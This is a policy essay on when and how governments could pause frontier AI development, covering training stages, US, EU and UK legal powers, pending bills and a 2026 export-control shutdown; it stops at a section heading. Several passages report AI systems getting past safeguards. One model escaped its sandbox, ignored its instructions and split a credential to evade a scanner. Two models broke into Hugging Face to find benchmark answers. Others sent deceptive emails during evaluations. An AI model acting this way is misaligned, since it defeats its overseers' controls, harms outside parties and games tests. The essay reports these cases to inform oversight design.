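# Government decisions to pause frontier AI development: powers, evidence, methods and costs

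## What it means to pause frontier AI

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary stop to some part of the work on the most capable AI models, with a stated or implied condition for resuming. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A company can pause its own work, several can agree to pause together, and a government can order a stop if it has the legal power. The most relevant reason for pausing here is suspected misalignment, meaning signs that a system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers did not intend.

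"Stopping AI" can mean stopping a model's release, its use inside the company that made it, or the training of new models. Public debate often fails to distinguish between these, and an order that stops the wrong one can fail to reduce the danger.

### From training to release

A developer first trains the model on thousands of specialised chips, which process huge amounts of text, code and images. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that material well. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and the training process strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. Much of the training meant to make a model safe also comes late. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* pointed out in October 2026 that models in development may not have completed this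 safety training, so they can behave worse than the models customers use.

Staff next run the model through safety tests and benchmarks, then use it internally, mostly to write code and run experiments. At release, the company offers the model to customers through an app or a paid connection to its servers, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, pairs each stage with its own safeguards: sealed-off computing environments ("sandboxes") during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

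Stopping a model's release keeps it away from customers, including criminals, and keeps a faulty model from acting in millions of places at once, but it doesn't affect what the model does on the company's own machines. Stopping internal use addresses that, but the company can still train a stronger successor. Stopping training prevents the successor but leaves every existing model running. These stages also overlap. A model may already run programs and use tools during reinforcement learning, and a safety test requires running a possibly dangerous model. An order to switch off a suspect model completely would therefore also end the experiments that could show whether it is dangerous.

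OpenAI met the problem in 2026 with an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what the model did when staff began using it under monitoring. In one evaluation, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the office messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, then got around the restrictions and posted the results. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when using it.

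OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access for staff. These results come from OpenAI's own account and assessment of its fixes, but the episode is still a clear example of both misalignment and a pause. A ban on release would not have prevented the incidents, because they happened during internal use.

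Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a later, more serious case in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark they were being tested on. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. A regulator who monitored only product launches would not have seen the prototype.

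### Models that build models

Break-ins are one reason to worry about a misaligned model before release, and the work that companies give their models is another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said that figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

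Frontier AI development could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. In a small example of this, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

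In Anthropic's data, people were still better than models at choosing what to work on. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models for a better next step. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. But at 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic said in June that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, though the companies are working towards it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, together with finding ways to keep people in the loop.

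Misalignment adds to the case for looking inside the company, because a model with a hidden fault may pass it on to the next model it helps to train. Anthropic described a possible future in which today's rare misbehaviour compounds as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. Nobody has shown this happening, and Anthropic also described the opposite possibility, that well-aligned models find solutions people have missed. But a ban on releases would not stop faults from being passed on, because a company can use one model to train the next without releasing either.

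Pacing, also called a slowdown, is the milder alternative to a pause. It limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping work altogether. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines it more exactly as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified level of capability are developed within a given jurisdiction. A rule that a company must wait for outside evaluators to approve one model before it starts training the next would be pacing, while an order to stop all large training runs until further notice would be a pause. The difference is partly one of degree, because a long enough series of short pauses amounts to pacing.

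### Misuse is a different problem

Misuse occurs when a model causes harm by doing what its user asked, such as helping a criminal break into a bank. In the Hugging Face case, nobody had asked for a break-in. Hacking skill makes both kinds of incident dangerous, which is one reason people confuse them, but the remedies differ. A company can reduce misuse by checking who its customers are, refusing certain requests, or limiting the strongest version to trusted users. These measures don't help much if the model itself is the source of the trouble and its users are the company's own researchers.

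Most government action so far has concerned misuse, or at least capabilities that people could misuse. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. Officials then had OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers because, as Nolan reported, it showed capabilities similar to those behind the Anthropic restrictions. Newer rules also cover loss of control. The framework OpenAI published to show how it meets California's law and the European Union's code of practice covers it alongside offensive hacking; chemical, biological and nuclear risks; and harmful manipulation. Those other three categories mainly concern what people might do with a model. A body set up to address them will naturally focus on release, and it may have neither the access nor the habit of examining models earlier.

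### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The best-known early call for a pause came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

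The Future of Life Institute's open letter, which the labs did not heed, called for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not want to stop AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. The FAQs suggested defining the forbidden training runs by the amount of computation they used. They also conceded that the governance measures the institute hoped for would take longer than the six-month pause.

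*Coordinated Pausing*, a later paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tied pauses to test results, which earlier calls for a moratorium had not done. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until certain conditions were met. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the statement had over 50,000 signatories.

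In 2026 a frontier AI developer joined those asking for a way to pause. Anthropic wrote in a June essay that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It expected to slow down or pause itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one lab alone would change who the front-runner was and achieve much less. Some press coverage blurred the difference between wanting the option to pause and calling for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause, while Scientific American more accurately reported it as saying that companies should be ready to slow down.

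"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that employees of the leading companies published on 28 July, was misread in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warned of a "real risk" that capabilities would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for pacing the whole frontier do not exist. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for doing so.

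The AI staff who asked the US for a way to pace AI did not ask anyone to slow down now. Stan (2026) said so on the first day, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, but Hadas Gold's report for CNN opened by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

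Prominent signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. A copy of the list made on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. Mowshowitz quoted an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's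 had signed. He noted that xAI, Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

The signatories also disagreed about what they would do with the tools. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed but opposed any stop. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, complained that the wording let readers picture modest security problems while some signatories had extinction in mind. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and was needed to get so many signatures. That seems right, so although the letter is good evidence that insiders want the tools built, it is weak evidence about when they would want anyone to use them.

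By September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had gone further than the employees and argued for slowing down now. He had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing part in building its successors, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He used the word to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it.

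Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared slowing down at that point to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The 2023 signatories wanted to use the time to write shared safety protocols, so his objection amounts to saying that they would have had little evidence to base the protocols on. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. Anthropic committed to that step alone. The later steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, both of which would need state help.

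OpenAI moved in a similar direction, slowing some of its own development in August. In September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would put a check on training itself, well before release. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their proposal would require safeguards before each increase in capability.

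### What a deciding body has to settle

Anthropic's June essay says any proposed pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and developers must be able to verify that the others have stopped. The 2023 letter specified an activity to pause and a minimum length, but no particular government or inspector. The July 2026 letter left all of this open because its purpose was to get the tools built.

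A government that suspects a particular model is dangerous has to define what a pause would involve. Suppose officials hear that an unreleased system has broken out of its sandbox. A minister, a regulator, a court or the company's own board needs the authority to decide what happens next. They need evidence, and tracing an incident to a model can take time. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. They have to choose whether to restrict one or more of the model's release, its use by staff and the training of its successor. Somebody has to check that a program running in a private data centre has stopped. They also have to say when the restriction ends. Passing the existing tests may not be enough, because OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways that such tests had missed.

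## Which bodies can order a stop, and under what law

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law designed to let officials stop the training or internal use of an AI model. Bills that would create such a power are pending, and the US government meanwhile relies on voluntary arrangements and older laws written for other purposes. The European Commission can require a company to take a model off the EU market, but its powers mostly begin once the company offers the model to others. Britain has expert testers, but they have no power to issue orders.

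### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, after dropping an earlier draft in May. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the draft would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the draft. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against it with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly feared that the vetting would work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

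The June version cut the window to 30 days. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable ones. According to the fact sheet, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance for developing or releasing a model, so the order gives nobody the power to block one. The order also concerns hacking ability, which is a poor proxy for misalignment because a model can be mediocre at breaking into computers and still deceive its developers.

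Officials finished the framework in August and showed it to a handful of companies, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reconstructed much of its content from reports and people familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models qualify, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The framework does not appear to cover models with downloadable weights.

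Companies reportedly have to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the review is mainly a check on release. During the review, the model reportedly also sits in a high-security environment where the company's own employees have limited access to it. That would restrict internal use for up to a month, which few earlier proposals tried to do. But the restriction comes late in the model's internal use and doesn't limit training of the successor.

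The framework contains no known power to hold the model back, even if the reviewers find something alarming. The pressure comes instead from the Commerce Department's export controls, which took the two Anthropic models offline ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank, a left-leaning critic of the administration, calls this de facto licensing. That fairly describes how the government treated those two companies, but two cases in one summer don't establish how it will treat the next ones. A company that agrees to a request also has no order to challenge, so a judge may never examine the government's reasons.

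### What older emergency laws can reach

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put defence contracts first. It also lets officials demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could quickly restore the reporting requirement, which would give officials evidence about models still in training.

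Using the Act to stop a training run would be much harder. Government lawyers could argue that "allocating" facilities includes moving computing power from a company's training run to defence work. But Congress wrote the Act to get things produced, and the Act gives no express power to halt production because the product is dangerous. A developer would sue at once and would have a good argument.

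The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is faster. The president can declare a national emergency and block transactions the same day. But the threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and the transaction must involve some foreign interest. The president could therefore cut off a lab's foreign customers or investors, but would have very little power under the Act over an American company training a suspect model on its own American servers. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in February 2026, holding that it does not authorise tariffs, so a president who used it against domestic AI research would take a considerable legal risk.

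### The September accord and the missing board

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure staff fix the problems.

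On paper, the accord covers an earlier stage than the June order does, because it includes alignment during training, but it creates no legal requirement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quoted Trump calling it "morally binding" and described its terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves. Under the accord, only directors of the company concerned are in a position to stop anything. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

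Trump also said that day he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, noted that he named no members. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, but it's unclear whether this is the board he had in mind. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan reported that the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and has no statutory authority or budget.

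The Super Intelligence Force is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, its members include the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks. The Force has 120 days from the announcement, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes its purpose as to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI. That purpose could make it awkward for the Force to recommend a stop if one were ever needed.

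Members of the Force do hold powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research non-profit METR over agents that escaped their test environments. The FTC can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promised safeguards and did not keep them could face such a case. But the agency would need to show deception or likely harm to consumers, and its cases usually take months or years.

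### What the pending bills would allow

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), which would make government review of frontier models mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected.

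Cruz was also negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of any it judged unsafe, according to a summary of Reuters reporting (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own separate bill, which Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, took as a sign of unusual agreement between the parties.

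Two House bills with published texts go well beyond model release. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsors it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July, just after news of the Hugging Face break-in. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

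| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| Stages | Development, internal use and deployment | Running the model and giving users access; no mention of training |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
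| Duration | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | No fixed end |
| Challenge | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal district court in Washington, D.C. | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The Secretary can act before anyone has died, but must connect the suspicious behaviour to a disaster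 of that size and find that the risk is "present or impending".

That standard is easier to meet for an escaped model than for a quietly misaligned one. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Secretary could have argued that a model able to escape and attack a company unprompted might do far more damage next time. If researchers instead found an internal model subtly corrupting its successor's training data, the eventual danger might be greater but much harder to show to be "imminent".

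The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, covers quite small incidents, but only after they have happened. A model that hides a capability from a monitoring system would qualify even if it caused no damage. The incident must also occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", which may exclude the attack on Hugging Face because the models were taking a test. Government lawyers could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in one, but it's odd that a bill prompted by that attack leaves the point open.

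The Kill Switch bill would also affect training more than its wording suggests, because the orders it lists include stopping inference (running a trained model to produce outputs). Every attempt at a task during reinforcement learning is inference, so an order to stop all inference would halt that phase of training. A company could still start training a new model from scratch.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order covers modified versions of the suspect model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. The order must also state what the company has to show for the Secretary to lift it. The Kill Switch bill requires neither this coverage nor a stated condition for lifting the order.

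The FRONTIER Act sacrifices some fairness to let the Secretary act quickly. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning if the danger is too close, and the order binds the company as soon as officials serve it. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 more to decide. The Secretary must produce the evidence and carry the burden of proof, but may also choose the hearing officer. Courts can hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order. A Secretary could therefore stop a model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse and never defend the evidence before a judge. The bill limits this tactic by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts.

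One clause of the bill would make the bill's procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose. It could still use them on other grounds, such as foreign access, and an administration determined to restrict a model would presumably find one.

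### State laws and a lawsuit

The state laws in force mostly require developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, so California is one of the few governments with a legal right to information about models that nobody outside the company has used. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can order a company to stop training.

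New York came closer to a ban. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that rule and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect in January 2027. Both states could lose much of their laws to the FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

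The legislators who wrote these laws don't seem to think the laws are enough. In their September statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) asked the labs to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. They said the agreement would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments were moving.

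Campaigners have tried the courts instead. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the danger.

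A court can in principle halt development at any stage, because an injunction can forbid a company from training a model as well as from selling it. In an emergency, judges can act within days. But private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law must generally first show that they lost money or property through the practice they complain of, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that has not happened. A judge might also doubt that a general business statute is the right basis for halting an industry. Even without an injunction, a suit could force a company to hand over internal safety documents.

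### Europe and Britain

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, working through its AI Office, currently has stronger powers over models than any other body in these places. Developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can first demand documents and information from a developer. If those are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access through a technical interface or to the source code. A scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending a formal alert. If the Commission's evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level, it can request safety measures.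 Where necessary and appropriate, it can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A company that refuses the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Except in urgent cases, the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. It can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

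These powers suit a released model better than one still in the laboratory. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, so the Commission may learn of a powerful model early, but it could not use these powers to halt the training run. A company that withdrew a model from Europe could also keep running it in the United States.

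Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests frontier models with the companies' agreement and advises ministers. It has considerable expertise but no legal power to demand a model or block one. Nolan reported that in July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safeguards. Any agency with the power to order a stop would run the same risk in its own tests.

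A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had responded to such calls by indicating that agreement on international principles should come first. For now, a British minister worried about a model would have to persuade the company, or the government of the country where it operates.

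### Who should hold the power

Security agencies have the strongest claim to expertise in hacking and weapons, and they can read intelligence that other officials can't. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but Kahn pointed out that its staff do not necessarily have access to classified information. The two sides fought over the testing role while officials drafted the June order. Secrecy helps when a test result amounts to instructions for an attack, but it seriously hinders judging whether a model is misaligned, because many of the relevant experts work in universities, non-profits and rival labs and would never see the evidence. Trahan made a related argument for keeping oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

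A board reporting to the president could act fastest and draw on every department, but the events of May 2026 raise doubts about how independent it would be. Musk and Zuckerberg, two of the men who persuaded Trump to postpone the order, ran companies that it would have covered. The Straits Times also noted that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Neither fact proves that money or friendship decided policy, but if the board had no fixed terms and did not publish its reasons, the public would have no way to tell whether either had decided its policy.

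The president could also use the power against a company he dislikes. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026 over whether the company is a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar, but objects that nobody can check whether it was legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Kill Switch bill raises the same worry. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

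Some critics would rather not create the power at all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. His complaint applies most strongly to unwritten rules. A published statute with deadlines would address much of it, but not Sacks's fear that any such power tends to grow.

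The natural remedy for abuse would be an independent regulator whose commissioners a president cannot easily dismiss, but none of the American proposals with a published text creates one. The FRONTIER Act gives the power to order a stop to a cabinet secretary, and adds some independence by licensing outside organisations to assess the largest developers. An assessor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can ignore the referral, and the bill gives the assessor no appeal. Courts are more independent than any of these bodies, but they are better placed to review a stop than to order one, because they can act only when somebody brings a case and judges have no staff who can test a model.

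The best of these arrangements seems to be one in which an executive official can stop a model quickly, for a short time, and a court examines the evidence soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act is close to that, but it has two weaknesses. The word "imminent" may exclude slower kinds of misalignment, and for weeks no judge can examine the evidence. Allowing a court to review a provisional order within days would fix the second weakness without slowing the process much, since the order could stay in force during the review. Other designs give the company a seat on the deciding body, as with the committee in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a later section examines.

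### What polls show

Americans appear to favour government power over AI releases, at least when a question describes the danger. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, polled Republican voters in May. As Kahn reported the questions, 79% favoured government testing of models before release to ensure they are safe, and 87% favoured a government power to block the release of models that pose a national security threat. The second question, as reported, assumes the threat is real, which makes blocking easy to support, but officials will usually only suspect a threat.

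A Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans, conducted from 17 to 20 September, had a sponsor with less at stake. The Straits Times reported, in paraphrase, that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. A fair number of people therefore seem to want more safety work without slower progress. Neither poll, as reported, asked whether an official should be able to halt training inside a company on suspicion of misalignment, or which official people would trust to do it.

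## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The models came back about two and a half weeks later, and the episode is the best test so far of how a government stop works. However, fear of misuse prompted the order, and officials did not suggest that either model was misaligned.

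### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, outside firms and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch without finding a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

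Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a narrower way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports in general terms that, with the right prompting, the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. In David Sacks's account of the government's side, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

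The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and the law firm HSF Kramer reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter as applying "until further notice". The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too, but its older models kept running.

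The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. Sacks said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but if the results are right, the order removed very little hacking ability from public use. Officials could still reasonably have worried that if one bypass was known three days after launch, worse ones would follow.

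### How Anthropic got the models back

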